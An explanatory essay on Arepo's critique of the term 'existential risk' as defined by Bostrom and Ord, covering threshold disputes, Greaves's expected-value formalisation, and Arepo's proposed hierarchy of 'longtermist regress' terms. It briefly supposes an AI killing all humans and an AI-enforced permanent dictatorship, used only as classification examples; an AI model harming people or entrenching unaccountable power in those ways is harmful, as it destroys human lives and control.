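# Arepo's critique of the term "existential risk" as defined by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord

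## What Bostrom and Ord mean by "existential risk"

An existential risk is, roughly, a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose almost all of its future potential. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this sense in *Existential Risks* (2002), and Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, later shortened the definition to a single phrase in *The Precipice* (2020). The term matters most to longtermists, who hold that effects on the long-run future matter greatly, or most, when deciding what to do. Ord explains that, on this view, what matters most about people alive today may be how they shape humanity's long-run future, or fail to.

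Arepo, who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and argument), thinks "existential risk" is a poor term for longtermists to use. In October 2022 Arepo published two posts, one objecting to the term and one proposing replacements, and returned to the subject in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (2025), an essay about how the collapse of one civilisation would disadvantage the next. Much of the disagreement is over the exact wording of the definitions, which has changed since 2002 more than a quick reading would suggest.

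### How the wording changed

Bostrom began by classifying risks by scope and intensity. Scope ranges from a single person to all of humankind. A risk's intensity is "endurable" if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them beyond repair. A car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, which means the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom gives a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as examples of catastrophes that don't qualify, since humanity could eventually recover from either.

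Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) defined existential risk instead as a threat of "premature extinction" for intelligent life that began on Earth, or of a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for "desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes an extinction that no one could prevent. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, as Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

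"Desirable" is the more troublesome addition because it makes the definition depend on a value judgement. In 2002, desirability came into only one of the sub-categories, and Bostrom had already seen that nobody can sort the cases there without first knowing what is desirable. In his example, a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive. Even a smooth passage to a far more advanced civilisation eighty years from now would then be a major existential risk, since nearly all of those people would be dead before it arrived. Bostrom left this example unresolved.

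In the earlier paper, Bostrom also assumed that being alive is no worse than not existing, and he allowed that if this were false, extinction should not count as an existential disaster. By 2012 he was counting every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including any that some theory of value would rate as fairly benign.

Ord shortened this to risks "that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction no longer has its own clause and is instead one way that potential can be destroyed. Ord also dropped the words "permanent" and "drastic", though his idea of potential still implies permanence. In the second chapter of *The Precipice*, he takes humanity's potential to be the set of all futures still open to it, including those that depend on things nobody has invented yet. If humanity could one day regain an option, that option never left the set, so any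 loss of potential is permanent by definition. Ord's "humanity" also includes any new kinds of moral agent that humans create.

Ord counts a catastrophe as existential if it destroys all or nearly all of humanity's potential, so a collapse with some remote chance of recovery still qualifies. Beyond that, Ord writes, "I leave the thresholds vague". Michael Aird (2020), in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, worried that readers would take "destruction" to mean total destruction, and suggested "the destruction of the vast majority of" humanity's potential. A commenter replied that the change was not worth adding four words to Ord's short definition. Aird also stressed Ord's distinction between an existential catastrophe, which is the event, and an existential risk, which is the chance of that event. Other writers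 often blur the two, and Aird cites a paper on pandemics that gives the odds of one "causing an existential risk".

When Bostrom restates the 2012 definition a few pages in, he describes the threat as intelligent life permanently and drastically failing to *realise* its potential. This is broader than losing that potential, since a person can keep every opportunity in life and waste them all. Ord excludes such cases. If people squander the future through a long run of cruelty and neglect, with no decisive moment at which the better futures closed off, the result may be awful, but Ord does not attribute it to an existential catastrophe.

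### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

Ord divides existential catastrophes into three types by what humanity gets locked into. Extinction leaves a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia leaves a world whose civilisation is intact but fixed in a terrible form, "with little or no value".

An engineered pandemic that kills everyone is an example of extinction. Ord gave examples of the other two in an interview with Andy Fitch. In one, a disaster destroys civilisation and damages the environment so badly that the survivors and all their descendants remain foragers. In the other, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and enslaves its people, and nobody can ever escape.

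Ord counts a collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe only if it is unrecoverable. By collapse he means the worldwide loss of writing, cities, law and the other marks of civilisation, with life returning to what it was before farming. Even then, he expects that survivors would probably rebuild. Separate peoples have founded civilisations at least seven times, and survivors could start with domesticated plants and animals and whatever remained in the ruins. The Black Death killed between a fifth and a half of Europe's people without ending civilisation there. On Ord's terms, then, a collapse would usually be a dreadful setback rather than an existential catastrophe, although it would leave survivors more vulnerable to later threats.

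A dystopia also doesn't have to feel like one to the people in it. One possibility Aird quotes from *The Precipice* is a world where people deliberately replace themselves with machines that feel nothing, without noticing what has been lost. Freezing things as they are could also qualify, for instance if humanity gave up further technology forever. Ord admits that "catastrophe" is an odd word for a future that merely falls far short of the best. He compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may close off much of the child's life.

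Bostrom classifies existential risks differently from Ord. His 2012 paper sorts them into four classes, mostly by whether and how humanity reaches "technological maturity", meaning a command of nature and a level of production close to the highest feasible. Humanity can go extinct before reaching maturity, survive without ever reaching it, reach it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards. A stable world government that blocks new technology therefore belongs with failed recoveries in Bostrom's scheme, under "permanent stagnation", whereas in Ord's it looks more like a dystopia. The two agree on the main point, that extinction is one of several kinds of existential catastrophe.

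### Aird's overlapping diagrams

Ord's chart divides existential catastrophes into two main types, extinction and "failed continuation", in which humanity survives in a collapsed or dystopian civilisation. Aird, whose Forum name is MichaelA, redrew that division as the first of three diagrams in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020), a post meant to stop people from using related terms interchangeably.

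The second picture adds "global catastrophe". Aird borrowed a deliberately loose definition from a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. An event that kills ten million people or does ten trillion dollars of damage counts, one that kills ten thousand people or does ten billion dollars of damage doesn't, and the definition is vague in between. The circles for global and existential catastrophe overlap, with extinction in both, but neither contains the other. An influenza pandemic that kills ten million people and then passes is only a global catastrophe. A dystopia that its inhabitants wanted may be only an existential one, because it arrives without a spike in deaths or damage.

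The third circle is for "suffering catastrophe", an event that causes vastly more suffering than all the suffering on Earth so far. A permanent world tyranny in which billions live like slaves would be both a suffering catastrophe and an existential one, and also a global one if it involved enough bloodshed. But Aird allows for suffering catastrophes that are not existential. If the universe were one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, someone who thought this was the best humanity could ever have achieved would have to say that humanity had fulfilled its potential, so the catastrophe would not be existential. Aird acknowledges that where an outcome goes on the diagram depends on the moral theory of the person drawing it.

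Arepo started from these diagrams in October 2022. Arepo called Aird's post helpful but saw the need for it as a sign of a problem. Partly overlapping circles don't give a formal relation between concepts, and Arepo wanted terms that could be used in a calculation.

### Why longtermists wanted a category wider than extinction

The reasoning behind the wider category begins with extinction. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He held that the difference between the two wars is far bigger, because killing the last one per cent would also prevent all the history that would have followed.

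Bostrom quantified this using expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the probability of losing it all by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then have an expected gain of 10⁸ lives, a hundred million. This cautious estimate assumes that nobody ever leaves the planet. If humans settle the reachable universe, Bostrom's lower bound is 10³⁴ years of human life.

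This arithmetic depends little on how the future is lost. If the survivors of a collapse remain foragers, and their lives and those of their descendants add up to one per cent of the value that might have been, the loss is 99 per cent of the loss from extinction. It would be strange to exclude such a case just because some people are still alive. Greaves therefore defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. Greaves wants to include unrecovered collapse, permanent tyranny, and climate change so extreme that it permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support at any one time, even if it does not bring extinction any closer. The climate case does not fit very comfortably under any of Ord's three headings.

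These calculations depend on ethical assumptions. Bostrom assumes that people's lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. These assumptions come close to the total view in population ethics, on which a future is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so extra happy lives add value. Bostrom offers them as a simplified case and does not try to prove them. People who reject them may consider extinction much less bad. On a "person-affecting" view, which ties the value of an outcome to how it affects particular people, it is unclear how bad it is that future people never come to exist. But as Greaves observes, even those who doubt that extinction would be so terrible will probably want a word for a permanent tyranny, so the broader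 category has some appeal to people who don't hold the total view.

### Maxipok, and what Arepo accepts

Because the loss would be so large, Bostrom proposed a practical rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule is simpler than calculating expected value, but it can give a different answer. Suppose an existential catastrophe scores 0, a middling future 50 and the best future 100. One plan gives a 90 per cent chance of the middling future, another gives an 80 per cent chance of the best, and both otherwise lead to catastrophe. The first plan is better under maxipok because it is more likely to avoid catastrophe, but the second has the higher expected value, at 80 compared with 45.

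Bostrom only ever offered maxipok as "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", and had already called it "a kind of satisficing rule", one that settles for good enough, in 2002. In both papers, Bostrom's reason for caution is that there are other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. The example raises a different worry, because both plans serve the same end and the rule still picks the one with the lower expected value.

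Arepo criticises the term as a longtermist who strongly favours the total view. Arepo's 2025 essay considers the most ambitious longtermist hope, that human descendants will live around billions of stars, and argues that "existential risk" is a poor concept for people with that aim. Bostrom and Ord group futures with far fewer people together with futures in which people are less happy, and they don't specify how much loss, or how small a chance of recovery, counts as existential. Arepo argues that longtermists who think in these terms drift into following rules of thumb such as maxipok when they should be estimating expected value.

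## What Arepo finds wrong with the definitions

Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, accepts calling extinction an existential catastrophe but objects to the other half of Ord's chart, "failed continuation", in which humanity survives. Arepo thinks this branch "needlessly muddies the waters" and makes four objections to it. A reader could accept some and reject others.

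### Long futures with low welfare

Suppose human descendants settle the galaxy and last until the universe runs down, but live much worse lives than they could have. Bostrom and Ord can both call this an existential catastrophe, although nobody's existence was ever in danger. Arepo thinks researchers should ask separately how good future lives will be and how many there will be, because these are very different questions. It is also unclear how much welfare must be lost before the label applies.

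A longtermist who holds the total view can defend using one term for both kinds of loss. On that view, a galaxy with a tenth of the people, all equally happy, is about as bad a result as a full galaxy whose people each have a tenth of the wellbeing. But two losses of the same size may have little in common in their causes or in the evidence that bears on them. Knowing the odds of an asteroid strike doesn't help us predict how a galactic government would treat its subjects. Anyone trying to estimate the losses will have to do so separately, so Arepo seems right about how to do the research.

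The objection to the name "existential risk" matters less. Ardenlk, who commented on Arepo's post, strongly agreed with it but thought that changing the term to mean extinction risk would now be more confusing, because so much had already been written using the wider sense. Arepo also preferred new terms to redefining old ones. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about the word "existential", but takes it as a reason to rename the wider concept, which would still need a definition. She also suggests that the word could be kept if it referred to the existence of a flourishing future. That is a bit of a stretch, since by the same reasoning the risk of losing anything could be called existential.

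Ord's defence is that he deliberately left vague how much potential must be lost. But in a passage that Aird quotes in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord adds that an event counts as an existential catastrophe only if "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The "greater part" could be anything over half, but "very little remains" is much stricter, and a catastrophe has to meet both conditions. So a civilisation that achieves 40 per cent of the best possible value wouldn't qualify, while one that achieves 1 per cent presumably would. At 10 per cent it's hard to say. Aird classes smaller losses as "non-existential trajectory changes", where a trajectory change is a persistent change in how valuable the long-run future is, and adds that "non-existential" does not mean "not important".

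When Linch (2021) asked Forum users for a more precise definition in *How would you define "existential risk?"*, Aird doubted that people's estimates would change much if the bar were 75 per cent of potential lost rather than 99 per cent. Greaves would let "a large fraction" mean 90 per cent, but she also finds 50 per cent reasonable and thinks the definition should be vague because the concept is.

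Whether Aird is right depends on how value is distributed across possible futures. If nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best, the two thresholds pick out the same ones. If their values were spread evenly from worthless to the best, a threshold of 75 per cent lost would include a quarter of all futures, and a threshold of 99 per cent would include one in a hundred. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the view that nearly all futures fall near the two extremes in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought's *Against Maxipok* summarises. If they are right, the choice of threshold could change people's estimates a great deal.

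William Kiely, who also answered Linch, thought it felt wrong to say that a catastrophe had occurred in an "extremely, mind-bogglingly good" future just because a better one had been possible. He suggested an absolute bar of 10³⁰ units, where one unit is the value of a year in the life of one of the billion happiest people of 2020. If the 10³⁴ years of life in Bostrom's settled universe were equally happy, a future that just cleared Kiely's bar would contain one ten-thousandth of the possible value. That future would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's standard, judged on the total view, but not by Kiely's. Two people could agree on everything that happens in a future and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe, so Arepo's complaint about the threshold seems fair.

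### A happy civilisation that never leaves Earth

Arepo's next example is a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies, perhaps even survives that, but never spreads to other stars. Everyone in it might think that history had gone well. On Bostrom's figures, though, they get only one part in 10¹⁶ of the possible years of life. Arepo concludes that if everyone adopted a population ethic other than the total view, this would itself be an existential catastrophe. Arepo shares the total view but still calls this "needlessly biasing".

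The objection that nobody would notice the catastrophe is weak. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* shows that Ord already accepts this. He thinks climate change could lock in a disaster that arrives much later, and he dates the catastrophe to the locking in, much as we can call an illness fatal before the patient has symptoms. His examples of dystopias that people might want include worlds that forever fail to recognise some injustice and worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion.

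The step from a change of ethics to a catastrophe is weaker than Arepo suggests. A civilisation that sees no value in extra people has, at first, only declined to settle space. It may have hundreds of millions of years to change its mind, and Ord doesn't count squandered potential as an existential catastrophe unless some moment closed off the better futures. Bostrom's broader wording, about failing to realise potential, seems to cover the case. Greaves notes that never settling space is not an event, so one might not want to call it a catastrophe, but an event that made settlement far less likely could be one. By that distinction, the universal adoption of an ethic would qualify only if it were very hard to reverse.

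Arepo's conclusion also depends on measuring potential by the total view. A defender of Ord's definition could respond with Aird's answer to Linch, written in November 2021, almost a year before Arepo's post. Aird reads the definition as if it contained a "pointer" to whatever moral theories we find credible, how credible we find each, and how we combine them. Ord deliberately takes no stance on whether staying on Earth forever would be an existential catastrophe. If the total view is false, the happy civilisation may have lost very little, and Ord's definition doesn't imply otherwise.

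This answers part of the charge, because Ord's definition leaves readers to supply the total view themselves. But it moves the vagueness into the word "potential". Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 5 per cent chance that humanity will die out soon and a 50 per cent chance that it will instead live happily but be confined to Earth forever. A forecaster who holds the total view would report an existential risk of 55 per cent. One who thinks a long and happy stay on Earth is good enough would report 5 per cent. They would seem to disagree about the facts. Ord's definition can't settle which figure to use, because he chose not to define how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential.

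The pointer may also be less neutral than it sounds. One way to combine moral theories is to weight each one by its credibility and by how much is at stake according to it. A theory on which 10³⁴ years of life matter can then outweigh one on which they don't, even if we give it little credence. Other methods avoid this, but someone has to choose which method to use.

An earlier post on the Forum also argued that existential risk is badly named, but for a different reason. Preventing extinction makes sense on most moral views, whereas failing to reach the highest level of technology is a disaster mainly for those who want as many good lives as possible. Grouping the two makes the case against extinction seem to depend on that goal, which most people don't share. The concern there was persuading outsiders, while Arepo is concerned with how longtermists themselves think. In *Democratising Risk*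 (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue more broadly that abstract and ambiguous definitions often mask moral and empirical assumptions, which can distort which risks researchers prioritise and what policies they recommend. They want to separate the study of catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of human existence. Arepo doesn't go that far, accepting the total view but objecting to building it into the vocabulary.

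### Does "humanity" leave out other sentient beings?

Fai was the first to raise this under Arepo's post, asking why longtermists talk about "humanity" and "future people" when they could say "all sentient beings". Pablo replied with a passage from *The Precipice* in which Ord says he doesn't think only humans count. Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and so the only ones who can push the world towards what is best. Fai objected that a sentence such as "future people matter morally just as much as people alive today" is about who matters rather than who can help, and that many readers will take it to mean humans.

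Pablo conceded that two phrases could be misread. "Future people" may suggest only humans, and "humanity's potential" may suggest the value that humans could experience, when Ord means the value they could create. The first has easy substitutes, such as "future sentient beings", but Pablo wasn't sure there was a good one for the second. Arepo answered that "people" is easier to write, that philosophers often use "personhood" for more than *Homo sapiens*, and that few philosophical longtermists would exclude animals. Fai pointed out that people could once have defended "mankind" as easier to say, too. Arepo's answer is slightly awkward, since the rest of the post is about how a convenient word can carry an assumption that nobody argued for.

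### Foragers, tyrants and premature extinction

Arepo also thinks longtermists can do without "permanent" and "unrecoverable". Bostrom imagines survivors of a collapse who can't recover because earlier generations have used up the easily accessible coal, oil and ores. Ord imagines inescapable tyrannies. He expects even these to end, "as they eventually must", but thinks humanity would then be more likely to collapse or go extinct than to fulfil its potential. In both cases humanity stays on Earth and dies out much sooner than if it had spread into space. Almost all of the loss comes from that early end, so Arepo would class both as premature extinction.

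Bostrom's figures support this. Suppose a tyranny rules a billion people for a billion years and makes each year of life as bad as it would otherwise have been good. Compared with a happy Earth, the loss is equivalent to 2 × 10¹⁸ good years of life. Never settling the universe would lose at least 10³⁴ such years, five thousand trillion times as many.

Classifying a case by how it ends obscures when the damage was done. If a collapse this century leaves foragers whose descendants last for hundreds of millions of years, the last of them will die long after anyone could have done anything about it. Ord would date the catastrophe to the collapse, which people can still prevent. Arepo could reply that the collapse is bad because it raises the probability of premature extinction. That would account for the timing, but it requires estimating how much the probability rises, which the category alone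 doesn't show.

Arepo admits one exception, a totalitarian government that rules the universe until its heat death, since nobody dies out early there. Arepo suggests that Ord doesn't find such a regime plausible, given his remark that dystopias must end. Arepo adds that if it is plausible, it belongs with the low-welfare futures and is no more "existential" than they are. Ord's remark is weak evidence about what future technology will allow, and Forethought takes seriously the possibility that values, institutions and distributions of power could become locked in during the coming century. Reclassifying the case is reasonable, but if people's lives under the regime were worse than not existing, it would be worse than extinction, and a longtermist needs a way to say so.

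Greaves tests the need for permanence with an example in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies. After 2200, things go back to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value is as great as from human extinction, but it isn't permanent and humanity doesn't go extinct early. Greaves thinks we might want to exclude this case because it doesn't resemble the real dangers, and a condition of permanence would do that. So the condition isn't entirely superfluous, although here it only excludes an example that Greaves calls unrealistic.

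### How small a chance counts as "unrecoverable"?

If "unrecoverable" doesn't mean that recovery is strictly impossible, it must mean that recovery is very unlikely, and Arepo sees no natural threshold for that. Suppose humanity has a 50 per cent chance of settling the universe today. One disaster might reduce that to 30 per cent, another to 5 per cent, and a third to one in a million. Even a one-in-a-million chance is worth a great deal to someone who maximises expected value, because a millionth of 10³⁴ years is 10²⁸ years, ten billion times more than Earth alone could offer. Arepo finds it hard to imagine a realistic tyranny or shortage of resources so hopeless that such a person would give up.

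Our present chances are also very uncertain. Arepo says that, on some assumptions, the risk of premature extinction is high enough that we might already be in an "unrecoverable" state. Arepo doesn't intend this as a reductio ad absurdum, and is willing to say that even the 2008 financial crisis made premature extinction a little more likely.

In the 2025 essay, Arepo describes the result as a paradox in which "nothing and everything is an existential risk". If losing our potential means losing every chance of a flourishing future, then no collapse that leaves survivors counts, however many times civilisation falls. If any reduction in that chance is enough, almost every setback counts.

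Ord doesn't accept the strict reading, since he counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe even if it leaves "some remote chance of recovery". To that extent, Arepo is wrong that humanity "always" keeps its potential under the classic definition. But Ord's allowance is hard to reconcile with his account of potential as the set of all futures still open to humanity, because that set still includes the futures that would follow a recovery. To say that such a collapse destroys humanity's potential, Ord has to give likely futures more weight than unlikely ones.

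The allowance also makes claims about particular catastrophes hard to test, which is a different problem from the vagueness, ambiguity and bias that Arepo complains of. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, so everyone else can rationally go on hoping for the rest of human history, and none of them could confirm that recovery would never come. A recovery would refute the claim that there was no chance of one, but not the claim that the chance was remote, because humanity might have been lucky. Greaves would call that an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event about as good as the first was bad. A definition can't be true or false, so any charge of untestability has to be against claims of this kind. It would apply just as much to Arepo's preferred question of how likely civilisation is to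 reach the stars.

Greaves offers a way to resolve the paradox by asking what "potential" could mean. If it means the best future still possible, almost nothing can reduce it, because a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore even an extinct humanity. This definition also wrongly implies that a world dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown leaves humanity's potential intact, since the best future is still possible. Potential could instead mean how well things would be expected to go if humanity followed the best possible course. But this leaves out many of the cases people fear, which are catastrophes because we don't expect humanity to follow that course. Greaves concludes that loss of potential only makes sense as loss of expected value, and that using the term "expected value" would be less confusing.

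Her version compares the loss with what immediate, painless extinction would cost. An event is an existential catastrophe if

(expected value before − expected value after) > α × (expected value before − expected value given extinction)

where α is a large fraction, such as 0.9. Let a flourishing future be worth 100 and everything else 0, and let the chance of flourishing be 50 per cent, so that the expected value is 50. If the dictatorship has a 1 per cent chance of falling, and its fall would restore the old prospects, the expected value drops to 0.5. This is 99 per cent of the loss from extinction, so the dictatorship qualifies. A financial crisis that lowers the chance of flourishing from 50 to 49.9 per cent costs 0.2 per cent as much as extinction, and doesn't. Nor does a poor outlook today mean that we are already living after a catastrophe, since the definition applies to events that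 make the outlook worse.

So some events count as existential risks and others don't, but the cut-off is still arbitrary and can mislead. Zach Stein-Perlman, in reply to Linch, pointed out that definitions based on fractions go wrong once an earlier catastrophe has left very little to lose. In the example, an event under the dictatorship that reduced the expected value from 0.5 to zero would be a second existential catastrophe, although it destroyed only a hundredth as much expected value as the first.

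Small losses can also add up without any one of them reaching the threshold. Ten setbacks that each remove 20 per cent of the remaining expected value would together remove about 89 per cent of the original value, yet none would count as an existential catastrophe even with α at 0.5. One could treat the series as a single event, but then whether it counts depends on where one decides the series begins and ends. Stein-Perlman advised people to stop sorting risks into existential and non-existential and just talk about expected value. Someone choosing which of the ten setbacks to work on would need to know how much value each would remove and how likely it is, but wouldn't need α.

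## The terms Arepo proposes instead

Arepo wanted terms that could be used in an estimate of expected value, and Arepo's first post ends with four qualities to look for. The key concepts should have well-defined formal relations to one another. Categories should mark differences in kind, such as between plants and animals, rather than differences in degree, such as between mountains and hills. The language should be as natural as possible. It should also be precise enough not to evoke ideas that the definition leaves out. Arepo expects naturalness and precision to conflict in practice.

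Arepo introduces the terms in the second post. Arepo cares less about the words than about how the concepts relate, and invites readers to suggest better words that keep the same relations.

### The hierarchy

Every term has a positive and a negative version. In the negative version below, each indented entry is a kind of the one above it:

- Longtermist regress: a noteworthy fall in the expected value of the long-term future.
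  - Average wellbeing decrease: an event that noticeably lowers average wellbeing per person.
  - Contraction: an event that noticeably lowers the number of people we expect there to be.
    - Sub-milestone contraction: an event that sets back technology, politics or some other progress without taking us back past a key milestone.
    - Milestone contraction: an event that does take us back past one.
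      - Premature extinction: the dying out of all sentient human descendants long before the universe runs down.

Longtermist regress is close to a trajectory change for the worse, but it doesn't have to persist. A short period of enormous suffering could lower total value as much as a slight worsening that lasts forever. Pandemics, economic turmoil and failing states all count as regress to the extent that they change the expected value of the future. Arepo intends this breadth as "a feature, rather than a bug", because it leaves open the possibility that longtermists can do a lot of good by working on small but likely setbacks.

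The number of people in a contraction is a total over time. Ten billion people for a thousand years and one billion for ten thousand years both come to 10¹³ years of life, so a catastrophe could cause the same contraction by shortening humanity's future or by reducing its population.

A milestone is a recognisable achievement that seems essential on the way to astronomical numbers of people. It doesn't have to be good in itself. One example is the start of the "time of perils", the period in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet spread far enough to be safe. Arepo thinks this period is almost impossible to avoid, because moving enough mass to found a self-sustaining colony takes far more energy than diverting an asteroid, and anyone who can divert an asteroid could do huge damage with one. Most of the milestones are technological, but Arepo allows for political ones too.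 Getting rid of nuclear weapons wouldn't count as a technological contraction, since that term covers only the loss or delay of beneficial technology.

### Four cases

The simplest case is human extinction this century, which would set us back past every milestone and, unless someone else takes our place, prevent nearly all the lives that might have followed. If an AI killed everyone, the result would be slightly awkward to describe in terms of technology, because the AI would look like very advanced technology. Arepo suggests that if technology means the capacity of sentient agents to achieve their goals, its level after such an extinction would be zero or undefined.

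If society loses the ability to make most industrial and later technology, MacAskill calls this a "civilisational catastrophe" and Arepo calls it a "preindustrial technological milestone contraction". Arepo admits that this name gives up some naturalness for consistency. Unlike Ord's "unrecoverable collapse", Arepo's term applies whether or not the survivors eventually rebuild.

A financial crisis delays progress without destroying industry, so it is a sub-milestone contraction if the delay noticeably reduces the expected number of future people. The delay could do that by giving humanity more time to destroy itself. The full name would be a "time of perils sub-milestone contraction", because names of this type begin with the stage the world has already reached.

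The fourth case is a stable tyranny that spreads across the universe. Arepo classes this as a decrease in average wellbeing and a technological milestone *expansion*, and says it could be much better or much worse than premature extinction. With Bostrom's 10³⁴ years of life, even lives a hundredth as good as a happy one would be worth 10³² happy years, far more than the 10¹⁸ possible on Earth. If the lives were slightly worse than not existing, their number would make the future an astronomical disaster. Ord's "unrecoverable dystopia" could describe either outcome. The new terms do better here because they show which quantity rose and which fell, though the reader still has to work out the total.

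### Heitzig's counterexample

In the original version of the second post, every longtermist regress had to be either a contraction or a decrease in average wellbeing. Arepo reasoned that expected utility is the expected number of people multiplied by the expected value per person, so it can't fall unless one of those two falls. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician who works on collective decision-making and formal ethics, replied that this is true only if the two are independent, which they probably aren't.

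Heitzig compared two futures. In Future A, population and wellbeing are both certain, while in Future B they depend on a coin toss. Population is in gazillions of person-years, and wellbeing in units per person per year.

| | Population | Wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, for certain | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B, if heads | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| B, if tails | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| B, expected | 4 | 4 | 7 |

An event that moves the world from A to B makes the future worse and is a longtermist regress, since the expected total falls from 9 to 7. But by Arepo's definitions it is also an expansion and an increase in average wellbeing, since expected population and expected wellbeing both rise from 3 to 4.

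The two expectations for B multiply to 16 rather than 7. The difference is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together:

expected total = expected population × expected wellbeing + covariance

If the coin lands heads, population is 3 above its expected value and wellbeing is 3 below. If it lands tails, the signs are reversed. The product of the two deviations is −9 either way, so the covariance is −9, and 16 − 9 = 7. This sort of negative correlation is plausible, since a civilisation that treats its members as expendable might spread quickly and be miserable, while one that looks after everybody might stay small.

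Arepo conceded the point and doubted that expected utility could be split cleanly into simple factors without strong assumptions. Arepo then edited the post to move contraction and average wellbeing decrease from the "core" concepts to the "heuristical" ones, leaving only longtermist progress and regress in the core. Arepo also added a note to the chart, where a contraction now counts as a regress if average wellbeing also falls or stays about the same, and vice versa.

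If "average wellbeing" means expected average wellbeing, the new condition doesn't guarantee that expected total wellbeing falls. In the reverse of Heitzig's example, going from B to A, expected population and expected average wellbeing both fall from 4 to 3, which meets the condition, but the expected total rises from 7 to 9. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how population and average wellbeing vary together.

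So the hierarchy lost the formal link between its top two levels, which had been Arepo's first requirement for good terminology. Arepo had criticised longtermists for relying on heuristics and now proposed two more, but considered them more accurate than the division into existential and non-existential risks. The reply to Arepo was that the distinction still makes sense in thought experiments, but perhaps less in practice unless one can argue that the correlations are weak.

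In the 2025 essay, Arepo avoids the problem by assuming that quality of life per person is constant. With wellbeing fixed, the covariance is zero and the expected total depends only on expected population. Arepo adds that life would probably be worse after a catastrophe, which would strengthen most of the essay's conclusions. That may well be right, but the assumption postpones the question of wellbeing, which the hierarchy had at least included.

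### Ethics, aliens and bad lives

When a reader asked for the best case for keeping the traditional terms, someone suggested that Arepo's framework seems to build a utilitarian total into longtermism, even though longtermism is compatible with many ethical theories. Arepo replied that "wellbeing" is a broad word and that the same structure could hold any concerns consistent with longtermism, "which is still basically consequentialist". This would only require replacing "average wellbeing" with something like "average value". Arepo would have preferred that, but couldn't find a phrase that fitted on the diagram without seeming to refer to what the average person values.

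Greaves and MacAskill would dispute the remark about consequentialism. In an abstract quoted in *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, they argue that their case holds under plausible variations in population ethics, and that a version of it about what we ought to do plausibly follows even for non-consequentialists.

Changing the label also wouldn't remove the total. If only the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives matters, halving the population without changing anyone's wellbeing would leave the value of the future unchanged. We could still write that value as the number of people multiplied by the value per person, but we would have to say that the value per person had doubled. An increase in value per person would exactly offset every contraction of this kind, so we couldn't judge how good the future was by counting people.

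Arepo's objection about a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies also applies to the new terms. Under them, an event that makes people less likely to leave Earth is a contraction, and dying with the sun is premature extinction. "Contraction" is an improvement, because someone who rejects the total view can agree that there will be fewer people without agreeing that anything has gone wrong. But "premature" suggests that the civilisation ought to have lasted longer, and "regress" explicitly means that the future got worse.

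Another commenter pointed out that human extinction need not be a contraction. Aliens might settle the space we would have used, or intelligent life might evolve again on Earth. If the aliens turned every available resource into as much wellbeing as possible, our extinction would be an expansion and would raise average wellbeing. The definitions allow this because Arepo uses "people" as shorthand for anything that generates value, wherever it comes from, but defines premature extinction only in terms of human descendants.

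Arepo called the point reasonable but out of scope. Elsewhere, Arepo says one reason to ignore aliens is that our decisions matter far more in a universe where nobody would replace us. If there were a 50 per cent chance that aliens would use everything we left behind as well as we would, the expected loss from human extinction would be half as large as if we were certainly alone, but still enormous. The thread mentions *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord conclude that the probability that we are alone isn't negligible, even if we are very optimistic about alien intelligence.

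But the objection is serious for someone confident that aliens would take our place. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* considers two hypotheses: that spacefaring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity creates one, and that ours would produce about as much utility as the others. If both hold, longtermists might do better to work less on preventing extinction and more on "alignment" (roughly, getting powerful AI to have the right values) in the futures where humanity does spread. Arepo thought it would be better to assess the prospects of another species that evolved on Earth separately, and add them to ours, than to blend the two.

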